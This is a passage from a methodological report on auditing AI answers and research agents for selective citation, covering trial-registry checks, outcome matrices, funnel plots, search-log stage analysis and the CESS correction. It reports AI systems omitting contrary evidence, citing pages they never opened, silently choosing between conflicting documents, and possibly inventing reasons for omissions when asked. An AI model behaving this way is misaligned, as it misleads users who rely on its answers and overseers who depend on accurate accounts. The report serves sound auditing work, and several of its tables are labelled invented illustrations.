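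*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026), a literature review, describes a study in which 46 of 147 properly registered trials published a different main outcome from the one they had registered. Across 27 such studies, the median rate was 31%. The changes in stroke trials followed a suspicious pattern, with negative findings tending to go with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones.

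A mismatch doesn't prove bias, though. Researchers sometimes change an outcome for good reasons before they have seen any data, and many registrations are too vague for a precise comparison. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 13% of the outcomes in early registrations had complete definitions. About two-thirds of planned outcomes had changed by the latest version, but often the change only filled in a missing detail, such as whether the researchers would analyse the outcome as a number or as a category.

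For an AI answer, the auditor can compare the plan, the publication and the answer. If a planned outcome is missing from both the paper and the registry, the model had no result to report. If researchers posted the result on the registry but left it out of the paper, the auditor has to decide whether a reasonable search would have included the registry. Checking the registry seems fair to expect of a research agent writing a long medical report, but not of a chatbot giving a three-sentence answer.

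Registries also let the auditor check the whole pool by repeating the audit with only trials registered before they began. Nobody knew these trials' results when they were registered, so the auditor can count how many later went unpublished. This is often impossible outside medicine because few other fields register studies so consistently.

### The ORBIT outcome matrix

When there is no registry entry, reviewers can look for gaps by comparing the papers with one another. The best-known method comes from the ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials) project. Reviewers draw a table with a row for each study and a column for each outcome, and mark each result as fully reported, partly reported or missing. "Partly reported" includes results that a paper calls "not significant" without giving figures.

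At least two people then classify every incomplete cell, using nine categories. Four of these indicate a high risk of bias:

- The paper states only that the result was not significant.
- The paper states that the researchers analysed the outcome but gives no result.
- The researchers clearly measured the outcome and probably analysed it, but left it out because it was not significant.
- The paper doesn't mention the outcome, but experts think that the researchers probably measured it and dropped it for the same reason.

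The risk is low or absent if the researchers probably never measured the outcome, or reported it as significant without giving enough detail.

Kirkham and colleagues apply the matrix to 12 trials of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. Eleven reported how many patients had at least 50% fewer seizures, but only six fully reported how many had no seizures. Researchers have to count each patient's seizures to know whether they fell by half, so those in the other five trials must also have known how many patients had none.

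Reviewers can also use the classifications in a statistical adjustment. In the topiramate review, the adjustment raised the estimated relative risk of nausea and vomiting from 1.50 (95% interval 0.71 to 3.15) to 1.90 (1.08 to 3.59), which made the increase in risk statistically significant.

The method depends on expert guesses, which can be wrong. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, classified trials of magnesium for asthma and then wrote to the trials' researchers to check. Eight trials had not reported hospital admissions, and their classification proved correct for only one. In three of the others, every patient was already in hospital, so admission could not be an outcome. Two more had not measured it. The assessors did better on lung function. They were right about three of four trials and got no reply about the fourth.

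### An outcome matrix for an AI answer

An auditor can use the same layout to find results that a source reports but the answer omits. These omissions are a form of selective excerpting, and they are easier to measure than dropped qualifications because the auditor can count outcomes individually.

Suppose a trial reports five outcomes, three of them favourable, and the answer gives only those three. If the answer had picked three of the five at random, it would have picked exactly those three one time in ten. That is too common to prove much, so the auditor needs more rows. Here is an invented matrix for three trials that an answer cites, with the results it mentions in bold:

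| Trial | Length of cold | Severity | Days off work | Antibiotic use | Stomach upsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Better** | **Better** | **Better** | No difference | Worse |
| 2 | No difference | **Better** | No difference | Not reported | Worse |
| 3 | **Better** | No difference | Not reported | No difference | Worse |

The answer gives all five favourable results and none of the eight others. If the model had chosen results at random within each trial, the chance of this would be 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 0.6%.

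Reading down the columns shows whether a fair rule could explain which results the answer reported. A rule of always reporting the length of the cold would have included trial 2's finding of no difference. A rule of reporting each trial's main outcome might produce this pattern for trials 2 and 3, which the auditor can check in the registry. But neither rule explains why the answer never mentions stomach upsets, although all three trials found more of them.

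The two "Not reported" cells don't count against the answer because the gaps are in the papers. The auditor can classify these gaps with the ORBIT categories to see whether the trial reports were selective too.

Side effects need careful labelling, because a finding of no difference in stomach upsets would favour the supplement. ORBIT has a separate set of categories for harms, partly because papers report them differently. For instance, a paper may give only the total number of side effects, which hides any increase in a particular one.

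The auditor should also choose the columns before reading the answer, because trials often report more outcomes than a short answer could cover. For some conditions, researchers have agreed on a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial should measure. Kirkham and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for one in the public COMET database, and an auditor can do the same.

### ROB-ME and whether the missing evidence matters

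Finding a gap doesn't show that it changes the conclusion. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023), in *ROB-ME*, describe a tool for making that judgement about a meta-analysis. (The name stands for Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence.) It has four steps:

1. Choose which meta-analyses to assess and define which studies belong in them.
2. Find the eligible studies whose results are missing, using a matrix like ORBIT's along with registries and protocols.
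3. Consider whether whole studies might be missing because of their results.
4. Answer eight questions, which lead to a rating of low risk, high risk or "some concerns".

Four of the eight questions concern studies that reviewers know about but have no results for. Reviewers mainly judge whether adding those results would noticeably change the combined estimate. The other four concern studies that nobody has found, so reviewers have to rely on indirect signs such as funnel plots.

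ROB-ME needs a fairly complete list of eligible trials and people who know the subject. Its ratings depend on assumptions about results that nobody has seen. It works best for randomised trials, because other kinds of study seldom have public plans to compare with.

In an audit, the same question is easier to answer, because the results missing from the answer are available in the pool. The auditor can combine the cited studies, then combine the whole pool, and compare. These are invented results for the ten supplement trials:

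| Size of trial | Standard error | Days saved, cited trials | Days saved, uncited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Small | 0.5 | 1.4, 1.6 | 0.3, 1.3 |

The standard error measures how imprecise a result is, so large trials have small ones. A standard weighted average, which gives precise trials more weight, shows a benefit of about 1.0 day for the four cited trials and 0.5 for all ten. A random-effects model, which allows the true benefit to vary and so gives small trials relatively more weight, raises the average for all ten to 0.6. Either way, the benefit in the trials the answer cites is roughly double the benefit across all ten. This may not matter to every reader, but some might well buy the supplement to save a day and not to save half a day.

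This comparison requires results on the same scale. If the trials measured different things, or the sources are not quantitative studies, the auditor has to read the sources to judge the effect of the omission.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

Missing studies may leave a trace in the pattern of published results, even when nobody knows which studies are missing. A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with effect size on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, so the largest studies sit at the top. The results of small studies vary more by chance, so their dots spread out at the bottom. With no bias, the dots form a rough upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished, one bottom corner will be emptier than the other.

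Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, replaced judgement by eye with a regression:

$$\frac{y_i}{s_i} = a + b \times \frac{1}{s_i}$$

Here *y* is a study's effect (on a logarithmic scale for odds ratios) and *s* is its standard error. Multiplying both sides by *s* makes the formula easier to interpret:

$$y_i = b + a \times s_i$$

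If *a* is zero, small and large studies find the same effect on average, and the funnel is symmetrical. The further *a* is from zero, the more the effect depends on the size of the study. Egger and colleagues treated a P value below 0.1, instead of the usual 0.05, as evidence of asymmetry because the test often misses real asymmetry.

They tried the test on eight meta-analyses that were each followed by a single large trial. Four of the trials contradicted the earlier meta-analysis. The funnel was asymmetrical in three of those four meta-analyses and in none of the other four.

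In *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011) advise against testing for funnel plot asymmetry when there are fewer than ten studies or when all the studies are about the same size. Most chatbot answers cite too few studies for these tests, although a research agent's report might cite enough.

Asymmetry also has causes other than missing studies. Small trials may be less rigorous, or may enrol sicker patients who benefit more. Small trials of magnesium after heart attacks suggested that it saved lives, but a very large trial later found no benefit. The funnel was clearly asymmetrical, but many of the small trials' favourable results were not significant, so Sterne and colleagues doubt that publication bias fully explains the asymmetry. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) similarly argued, in a reply to Egger's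 paper, that true differences between trials probably explained an asymmetry detected there.

### Why plotting only the cited studies is not enough

Asymmetry in a funnel plot of the studies that an answer cites doesn't establish that the model cherry-picked them, because publication bias can also cause it. Egger and Sterne both list citation bias and publication bias as possible causes. If an answer cites four favourable trials, the model may have ignored six others, or those four may be the only trials published. The plot and the result of Egger's regression would be the same in either case.

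The invented trials show a second problem. Egger's *a* is about 2.6 (P about 0.09) for all ten trials and about 2.3 for the four cited ones, though four trials are too few for the test anyway. The answer left out six trials, including all the contrary ones, but *a* hardly changed because the answer favoured high results about equally among small, medium and large trials. That moves the whole funnel sideways without making it more lopsided, and *a* measures only lopsidedness.

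The solution is to plot the entire pool and mark the cited studies in a different colour. The auditor can then compare cited and uncited studies that have similar precision:

| Size of trial | Average for cited trials | Average for uncited trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Small | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

At every trial size, the cited trials found a benefit about 0.7 days larger than the uncited ones did. Publication bias can't explain this, because all ten trials are published. Matching by precision matters because small trials in this pool report larger benefits. Without matching, an answer that cited mostly small trials, perhaps because they were free to read, would appear to favor large effects.

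There are 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 ways to pick one of the three large trials, one of the three medium trials and two of the four small ones. The answer cites the trials with the highest results in every group. If the trials were picked at random within each group, the probability of this would be 1 in 54, or about 2%. As with the odds-ratio test, this assumes that the auditor chose the direction in advance.

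With a bigger pool, the auditor can extend Egger's regression:

$$y_i = b + a \times s_i + c \times \text{cited}_i$$

"Cited" is 1 for studies in the answer and 0 for the rest, and more precise studies get more weight. The *a* term accounts for any general tendency for small studies to report larger effects. The auditor is interested in the *c* term, which is the extra effect found in cited studies compared with uncited studies of the same precision. It can still reflect a legitimate preference, such as one for better-run trials, so the auditor may need to add a term for quality. Nobody seems to have tested this version on AI answers, so it would be wise to try it first on answers with deliberately planted selection.

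### Selection models

Selection models also try to infer what is missing from a pool, but they work from P values. The simplest kind assumes that researchers always publish significant results and publish the others with a lower relative probability, *w*. If *w* is 0.2, a non-significant study is one-fifth as likely to appear. The model estimates *w* and the true effect together, by finding the values that best explain the mix of published results:

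$$\text{probability of seeing result } y = \frac{w(y)\, f(y)}{\int w(x)\, f(x)\, dx}$$

Here *f* is how often a result would occur if researchers published everything, and *w(y)* is 1 for a significant result and *w* for any other. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, which combines several methods of this kind, distinguishes two-sided selection, where any significant result gets published, from one-sided selection, where only significant results in the expected direction have an advantage.

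*Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias* (Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur, 2022) recommends using selection models more often. It reports that 85% of recent meta-analyses in top medical journals checked for publication bias only with funnel-plot methods. Those methods assume that small studies are more likely to be published if they find large effects, and that the largest studies are published whatever they find, which may not be true. Selection models also make assumptions, and are unreliable if something other than P values decided publication, or if there are too few non-significant studies to estimate *w*.

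For a meta-analysis linking a marker of inflammation to heart disease, *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses* estimated that significant positive results were between 7 and 31 times as likely to be included as other results. This estimate reflects both which results researchers published and which ones the reviewers found and accepted.

The same mixing would occur if an auditor applied a selection model only to the studies that an answer cites. Suppose non-significant studies are half as likely as significant ones to be published, and the chatbot is then half as likely to cite them. The model would estimate *w* at about a quarter, but it couldn't separate publication bias from the chatbot's selective citation. It is better to apply the model to the whole pool, to estimate how many contrary studies went unpublished. The auditor can measure the chatbot's selection by counting, because the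 pool includes the studies it didn't cite.

### Checking existing reviews with ROBIS and AMSTAR 2

Before using a systematic review as a ready-made pool, an auditor needs to know whether the reviewers were selective. Two tools address this.

*ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) assesses bias in systematic reviews in three phases. An optional phase covers whether the review's question matches the one the user wants answered. The main phase covers the rules for including studies, the search and selection, the collection and appraisal of data, and how the reviewers combined the results. The last phase covers whether the review's conclusions take account of any problems found. A review of poor trials can still get a good rating if the reviewers treat the trials as poor.

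AMSTAR 2 (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) is a checklist of 16 items about a review's methods. Seven items are critical, including those on whether the reviewers wrote a protocol, searched thoroughly, justified their exclusions and looked for publication bias. A review with more than one critical flaw gets the lowest rating, "critically low" confidence.

Both tools depend on what a review reports, so a careful review with a brief methods section can score badly. Users also need rules for unclear cases. *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma* (2026) needed four of its own before applying AMSTAR 2, including a rule that a search fails if it excludes papers by language without a reason. Whiting and colleagues had two people rate eight reviews with ROBIS, and the two raters gave the same rating 65% of the time and opposite ratings 10% of the time.

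The two tools can also give conflicting ratings. *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* (2025) applied both to the same reviews. AMSTAR 2 rated 73% as low or critically low quality, and ROBIS rated 81% as having a high risk of bias. For 9% of the reviews, one tool gave a rating of high quality and the other a rating of high risk of bias. A typical assessment took 51 minutes with AMSTAR 2 and 64 with ROBIS.

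If an auditor has time for only part of ROBIS, the questions on inclusion rules and on search and selection are the most relevant, because weaknesses there affect which studies enter the pool.

Applying either tool to the AI answer itself is less useful. Almost no chatbot answer has a protocol or a list of excluded studies, so nearly all would get the worst rating and the scores wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones. A research agent that records its search could meet more of the criteria. For ordinary answers, it makes more sense to borrow one question from ROBIS, whether the conclusion acknowledges the weaknesses of its evidence.

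### How far software can do the work

Registry comparison is the most developed of these tests. Ying and colleagues had three language models compare each trial's pre-trial registration with its latest version, which included posted results. For most details of an outcome, such as the measurement and any cutoff, the models extracted the detail from each version and then compared the two, but they compared time points directly. The majority decided each answer. The researchers tested the system on 150 trials with 2,292 outcomes.

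The models correctly matched 99% of the outcomes that appeared in both versions. They identified 96% of the planned outcomes that were missing and 98% of the outcomes added later. They also found every outcome whose priority had changed, for example from primary to secondary. Running them cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

For changes in an outcome's definition, sensitivity was 97%, and 95% of the outcomes flagged as changed really had changed. Because 84% of the matched outcomes had changed in some way, the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. These figures imply that the system also flagged roughly a quarter of the unchanged outcomes. The human raters saw one model's assessment while making their own, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

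The system has two bigger limits for an auditor. It compares records within ClinicalTrials.gov and doesn't read journal articles, where outcomes may be scattered through the methods, results and tables. It also can't judge whether a change was justified. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) moves towards linking registry records and articles by combining the records with information that language models extract from published papers. However, it tests the extraction on only 21 details of trial design and leaves testing on results, which an audit needs most, for future work.

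Models are less dependable when a tool calls for judgement. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) tested them on Cochrane's current tool for single trials, including the part on whether researchers selected which result to report. On that part, the models agreed with published Cochrane judgements 74% of the time and with the study's own reviewers 94% of the time. The models' judgements were the same in both comparisons, so the gap comes from disagreement between the two sets of human reviewers. Agreement on a trial's overall rating was between 58% and 70%. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) cites accuracy above 85% for an older, simpler tool that relies more on finding explicit statements in the text.

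Accuracy figures for ROBIS and AMSTAR 2 are harder to find, but researchers have already begun to delegate the work to language models. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* used Claude Sonnet 4 to extract the data and complete AMSTAR 2 in a single step. Until someone measures how well this works, an auditor should have people check at least the seven critical AMSTAR 2 items.

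In the table below, "automatic" means software can do the work with only spot checks, and "assisted" means a model can produce a draft for a person to confirm.

| Method | Data it needs | Automatic, assisted or human |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing registry versions and posted results | Dated registry records | Automatic, but a person judges whether a change was justified |
| Comparing registry plans with papers | Registry records and full papers | Assisted |
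| ORBIT categories for missing results | Full papers and knowledge of the field | Human |
| Outcome matrix for an AI answer | The answer, the full text of its sources and a list of important outcomes | Assisted |
| ROB-ME | A list of eligible studies, their plans and a meta-analysis | Human, with software for the calculations |
| Funnel plot and Egger's regression | Effects and standard errors from at least ten studies of different sizes | Automatic calculation, human interpretation |
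| Comparing cited and uncited studies | The whole pool, with effects on one scale | Automatic calculation once a person has confirmed the data |
| Selection model | Effects and standard errors from a fairly large pool | Automatic calculation, human choice of assumptions |
| ROBIS and AMSTAR 2 | The review, its protocol and its list of excluded studies | Assisted at most |

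## Using search logs to find where contrary evidence was lost

Tests on a finished answer can show that contrary sources are missing, but they can't show whether the system failed to find them or found them and left them out. The fix depends on which happened, since better queries won't help if the model ignores contrary pages it already has, and instructions to write a balanced report won't help if those pages never turned up. A search log can often show which happened, because it records the agent's queries, the results shown, the documents opened and the point at which the agent stopped.

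### Where a source can drop out

The supplement answer cited none of the five contrary trials. Suppose the search log shows that the search returned two of them and the agent opened one. In that case, the system lost three trials during the search, one when choosing which pages to open, and one when writing the answer.

Readers can also miss contrary evidence when an answer cites a trial without mentioning that its results conflict with the answer's conclusion. Three later papers did this with the β-amyloid study that Greenberg describes.

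| Where the source dropped out | What the log must contain to show it |
|---|---|
| Never retrieved | Every query, with the full list of results in order |
| Retrieved but not opened | The text of each result as the model received it, and the pages it opened |
| Opened but not cited | The page text that the model received, and the answer's citations |
| Cited but not acknowledged as disagreeing | The same page text, and the sentence that cites it |

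A search can return a page that never reaches the model. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, explains that Claude can write and run code to filter search results before they enter its context (the text available to it). If that filter removed a contrary trial, a log of the raw results would wrongly suggest that the model had seen the trial and ignored it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording which results entered the context, along with the version of the search index and the state of the task at the time. The log also needs to show how much of each opened page the model received, since some tools deliver a long page in pieces and the agent may stop after the first.

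A source may be "never retrieved" for several reasons, which an auditor can partly separate by rerunning the agent's queries alongside neutral ones on the same day. If "supplement common cold trial" finds the missing trials and the agent's "supplement shortens colds" does not, the wording is the likely cause. If neither finds them, the search engine may not have indexed the trials or may rank them too low. The agent may also have stopped searching too soon, so the log should record whether it chose to stop or reached a limit.

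*Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to the earliest stage where the error became unrecoverable. An auditor can use the same rule, so that a trial the search never returned doesn't also count as one the agent failed to open. The paper traced about 78% of failures on one set of hard search questions to a poor initial direction, but only about 6% on another set, so where searches fail on one kind of question may not be where they fail on another.

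### Comparing the two sides at each stage

Supporting sources drop out too, so losing contrary ones at some stage is selective only if they drop out more often. One question has too few sources to show this. Here are invented totals for 100 questions, each with five supporting and five contrary sources:

| Stage | Supporting sources that got through | Contrary sources that got through | Ratio of the two rates |
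|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 400 of 500 (80%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.60 |
| Opened | 300 of 400 (75%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 1.25 |
| Cited | 240 of 300 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 1.33 |
| All stages together | 240 of 500 (48%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 2.67 |

The three ratios multiply to give the last one, so the table shows how much each stage contributes, and here the search contributes most. If the developer fixed only the writing, so that the agent cited 80% of the opened sources on both sides, contrary sources would still appear half as often as supporting ones (24% against 48%). The checks for quality and chance that apply to the overall odds ratio also apply to each row.

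The closest real figures come from ordinary fact-finding. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked the documents that contained enough information to answer each question. Five of the agents never retrieved any of those documents in between 52% and 64% of their failures. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the figure was 48%.

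All six agents used the same search engine, but the average share of marked documents they retrieved varied by agent from 52% to 79%, so the difference must come from their queries. In a smaller test on the live web, where a model judged whether an agent had found enough evidence, search problems accounted for 68% to 88% of failures.

Searching for longer helped little. Between 77% and 94% of searches turned up no new relevant documents, and agents found most of their relevant documents early. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) similarly found that agents increasingly returned to documents they had already seen. These questions have a single correct answer, so the pattern may differ for disputed ones. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer would do better to add a query aimed at contrary evidence than to let the agent search for longer.

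Every query in a search log can be reasonable on its own even though none of them looks for opposing evidence. An auditor can see this gap only by comparing the whole log with the candidate pool. An auditor who looked only for visible mistakes might conclude that the problem lies outside retrieval. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), annotators marked just 2.9% of retrieval steps as errors, the lowest rate of any stage.

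### Estimating what the pool supports

That comparison normally requires a position label for every source in the pool. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Causal Evidence Selection Correction, or CESS, that needs labels only for the documents the agent opened, plus a rough prediction for the rest.

Each document has a score between +1 and −1, according to which side of the claim it supports. The method involves three quantities:

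- **The pool average** is the mean score of every document in the candidate pool. This is what the auditor wants to know.
- **The opened average** is the mean score of the documents the agent opened. It is easy to calculate but inherits the agent's selection.
- **The corrected estimate** starts from the predicted scores of the whole pool and adjusts them using the opened documents. A document that the agent was unlikely to open gets more weight.

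Pollsters do something similar when they reach too few young people and count each one more heavily. Before any stabilising, the formula is:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\, p_t\, s_t}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average predicted score and *N* is the number of documents in the pool. The agent can open up to *K* documents and opens *T*. For the document opened in round *t*, *Y* is its real score, *m* is its predicted score and *p* is the probability that the agent would choose it at that point. The probability that the search would continue as far as round *t* is *s*.

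Suppose a pool has four documents with scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the average is 0. The agent opens one document, choosing each supporting one with probability 0.4 and each contrary one with probability 0.1. The predicted score is 0 for all four.

| Document opened | Chance of this | Opened average | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either supporting one | 0.8 | +1 | 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625 |
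| Either contrary one | 0.2 | −1 | −1 / (4 × 0.1) = −2.5 |
| Average over many runs | | 0.6 | 0 |

Over many runs, the opened average is 0.6, which makes an evenly split pool look strongly supportive. The corrected estimate averages 0, as it should, even if the predictions are wrong. For example, predicting 0.5 for every document would give corrected estimates of about 0.81 and −3.25, which also average 0 over many runs.

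In a single run, however, the corrected estimate is either 0.625 or −2.5, and −2.5 is not a possible average. The estimate misses the true value by 1.0 on average, so it is no more accurate than the opened average, which always misses by 1.

Xiao and colleagues therefore shrink the estimate part of the way back towards the prediction and limit it to the range from −1 to +1. Halving the correction here and then applying the limits would give results of 0.31 and −1. These average 0.05, so a little bias returns, but the typical error falls from 1.0 to 0.45. The example favours shrinkage because the prediction of 0 happens to be right, whereas a bad prediction would pull the estimate in the wrong direction.

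#### How well the correction worked

The main test used 200 questions from the MS2 collection of medical reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two open models searched for four rounds per question. The average error was 0.174 for the opened average and 0.158 for CESS, a reduction of 9.2%. Without shrinkage, CESS had an error of 0.189, which was worse than making no correction.

The second test used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debate claims. Across 216 runs, CESS reduced the error after two documents by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229. But most of that improvement came from the prediction, because predicting the pool average without reading any documents gave an error of 0.240. On MS2, prediction alone did much worse than CESS (0.257), so the opened documents helped a lot there.

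A simpler method can also be more accurate than CESS. In a separate test with up to ten documents per search, Xiao and colleagues took the average for the opened documents and moved it three-quarters of the way towards the typical pool average from other questions. This gave an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS.

The correction cannot handle a document whose probability of being opened is zero, so the method gives an interval for the pool average instead. Suppose the agent could never reach the fourth document in the example. The other three have scores of +1, +1 and −1, and the fourth could be anything from −1 to +1, so the pool average must lie between 0 and 0.5. Intervals like this are safe but can be too wide to be useful. In one simulation, agents could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The intervals contained the right answer all 16,000 times, but a typical one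 would have covered about 96% of the possible range.

An auditor who has labelled a small pool by hand doesn't need CESS, because they can calculate the pool average directly from the labels. CESS is better suited to large pools, where labelling every document would cost too much and labelled documents from similar questions are available to train the prediction model.

#### Why correcting an estimate doesn't measure the damage

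A corrected estimate describes the pool, so an auditor can't use it to measure how much a search policy (the rules for choosing documents and stopping) changed what the agent read. Suppose another ranking of the same four documents reverses the probabilities, so that the agent is more likely to open the contrary ones. Over many runs, the opened average changes from 0.6 to −0.6, a difference of 1.2. The corrected estimate averages 0 under both rankings, so comparing corrected estimates would suggest that the ranking had no effect.

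Xiao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that recovers the same pool average under any search policy, because the difference between two such estimates is zero on average. Measuring a policy's effect requires changing the policy and recording what the agent opens. When they did this in 4,800 runs, the measured effect of the agent's document choices correlated at only 0.24 to 0.27 with the difference between the corrected estimates.

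#### Missing probabilities

CESS also depends on the probability of choosing each document, which most commercial systems don't expose. To record it, Xiao and colleagues had to replace Open Deep Research's web search with a fixed set of documents. The open web isn't a fixed set, and a page that the search engine doesn't return can't be selected at that step.

An auditor could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but a page that the agent opens in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never being opened in 100 runs. The formula gives rarely opened pages the most weight, so poor estimates of their probabilities could badly distort the result. For commercial systems, comparing the two sides stage by stage is more practical.

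### Answers written from search snippets

An agent can cite a page it never opened, using only the few lines shown in the search results. In the study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, these snippets made up 66% to 85% of the text in the agents' context, while opened pages made up 2% to 16%.

*Retrieved but Not Read* tested models on 225 facts that had changed since their training, such as which club an athlete plays for, and examined their search logs. With OpenAI's own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases. When Luna and six open-weight configurations received identical lists of ten results, the share of cases with no page opened ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%, depending on the model.

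In one case, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, citing an article on PayPal's website. Chriss's successor had taken over five months earlier.

Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets gave the outdated fact, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited an opened page. For sports questions put to the open-weight models, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%. Opening the page may not explain the whole gap, because opening one was left to the models, which may have done so more often for some kinds of questions than for others.

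Search snippets pose a particular risk of selective quotation because they can omit relevant text. They contained the up-to-date fact for 90% of the finance questions but for only 8% of the changes to drug labels (5 of 62), where the new wording was often deep in a long document. Qualifications and side effects tend to be deep in documents too, so an agent that reads only the snippets could report a trial's main benefit without seeing the sentence that limits it to smokers.

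For the same reason, a model may have seen contrary evidence in a source it retrieved but didn't open. If the snippet stated that a trial found no benefit, the model had that finding and didn't use it, but a snippet with only the trial's title and methods wouldn't have supplied it. An auditor who records the snippet text can tell these cases apart and count snippet-based citations separately in the stage-by-stage table.

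### Choosing between documents without saying so

The last two stages concern what a model does with conflicting documents it already has. Such conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (2026), which proposes a score for how answers handle them, cites earlier research in which 25% of questions led to contradictory evidence even when the wording was unambiguous.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied this situation in two very small models, Qwen 0.8B and Gemma 3 1B. Each question came with two documents that gave incompatible answers. For example, one dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. When asked to describe any conflict before answering, Qwen answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement.

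Even when the prompt asked Qwen to point out conflicts, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. Without a specific request, it did so in about 11%.

Assefa and Cho then looked for the choice in the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity during answers based on each document and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each new answer by how far its activity lay along that direction. Given one answer based on each document, they could tell which was which from these scores about 99% of the time for Qwen and 98% for Gemma. This still worked when they swapped the order of the documents.

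The signal also influenced which document the model followed. Strengthening it in one direction raised the share of Qwen's answers that followed the second document from about 52% to 75%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 32%. The effect on Gemma was much weaker. Whether Qwen disclosed the conflict depended on a separate and less clear signal. Adjusting Qwen's internal activity led it to mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where the prompt alone had failed.

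The readout adds less to an audit than one would expect from its accuracy. It was clearest while the model was producing its answer, and by then an auditor with both documents can tell which one the model followed by comparing them with the answer. The readout could be more useful as an automatic warning, because related internal activity was stronger when documents contradicted each other than when they agreed. That would require access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial systems. The study also covered only short factual conflicts, and much larger models may handle them differently.

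### Auditing with a partial log or none

Commercial logs can be misleading as well as incomplete. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models typically listed ten pages visited and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o models typically listed two and cited two, which would mean they cited nearly every page they visited if the logs were complete. But 7% of their citations were to pages missing from their own logs, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to little more than the pages the models cited.

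Trimming the log would remove a contrary trial that the model read but left out of its answer, so the auditor would blame the search for the model's omission. Strauss and colleagues want providers to record a permanent identifier and a relevance score for every page retrieved, and to pass both through to the final answer.

More recent documentation shows that developers can now get fuller records from some companies:

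- OpenAI provides the pages opened, the addresses of all pages consulted and usually the queries.
- Google provides the queries and the cited pages, but not the results that the model left uncited. An auditor therefore can't tell the first three stages of loss apart.
- Anthropic's 2025 documentation shows the queries and the address and title of each result, with the page content encrypted.

None of these records includes selection probabilities.

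Without a log, an auditor can still gather indirect evidence. If several neutral searches on the same day all return the contrary trials near the top, the system could probably have found them. The auditor can also read the pages the answer cites. If one of them is a review that describes all ten trials, the system cited a source containing the contrary evidence, although it may have seen only the snippet. Asking the chatbot why it left out a trial is less useful, because it may invent a plausible reason.

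The most informative test removes the search by putting the documents in the prompt. *Retrieved but Not Read* did this with outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When Gemma, a model with 31 billion parameters, had to find the evidence itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims. With the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt, it accepted none. The log confirmed that its failures came from not opening pages. The much smaller Qwen3 8B improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so about half of its failures remained even with the evidence in the prompt.

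For the supplement question, the auditor would supply all ten trials in random order and ask the original question again. Supplying only the missing trials would hint at the expected answer. If the new answer describes the trials as evenly split, the system probably lost the contrary ones while searching or choosing pages. If it still includes only the favourable trials, the writing stage is at least partly at fault. A balanced answer doesn't rule out a fault in the writing stage, because ten relevant trials in one prompt are easier to handle than the same trials scattered through a long search.

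## Changing the suggested answer to see whether the sources change

A search log can show that an agent lost most of the contrary trials while searching, but not why. The user may have hinted at an answer. The search engine may rank favourable pages first whatever the user says, or there may be more of them on the web. The agent may have taken its conclusion from the first pages it found, a possibility Leng raised about the diet reviewers. Any of these could produce the same one-sided list, and the statistical correction in *Search Shapes Conclusions* doesn't separate them either. To find out whether a suggested conclusion is responsible, an auditor has to change the suggestion and keep everything else the same.

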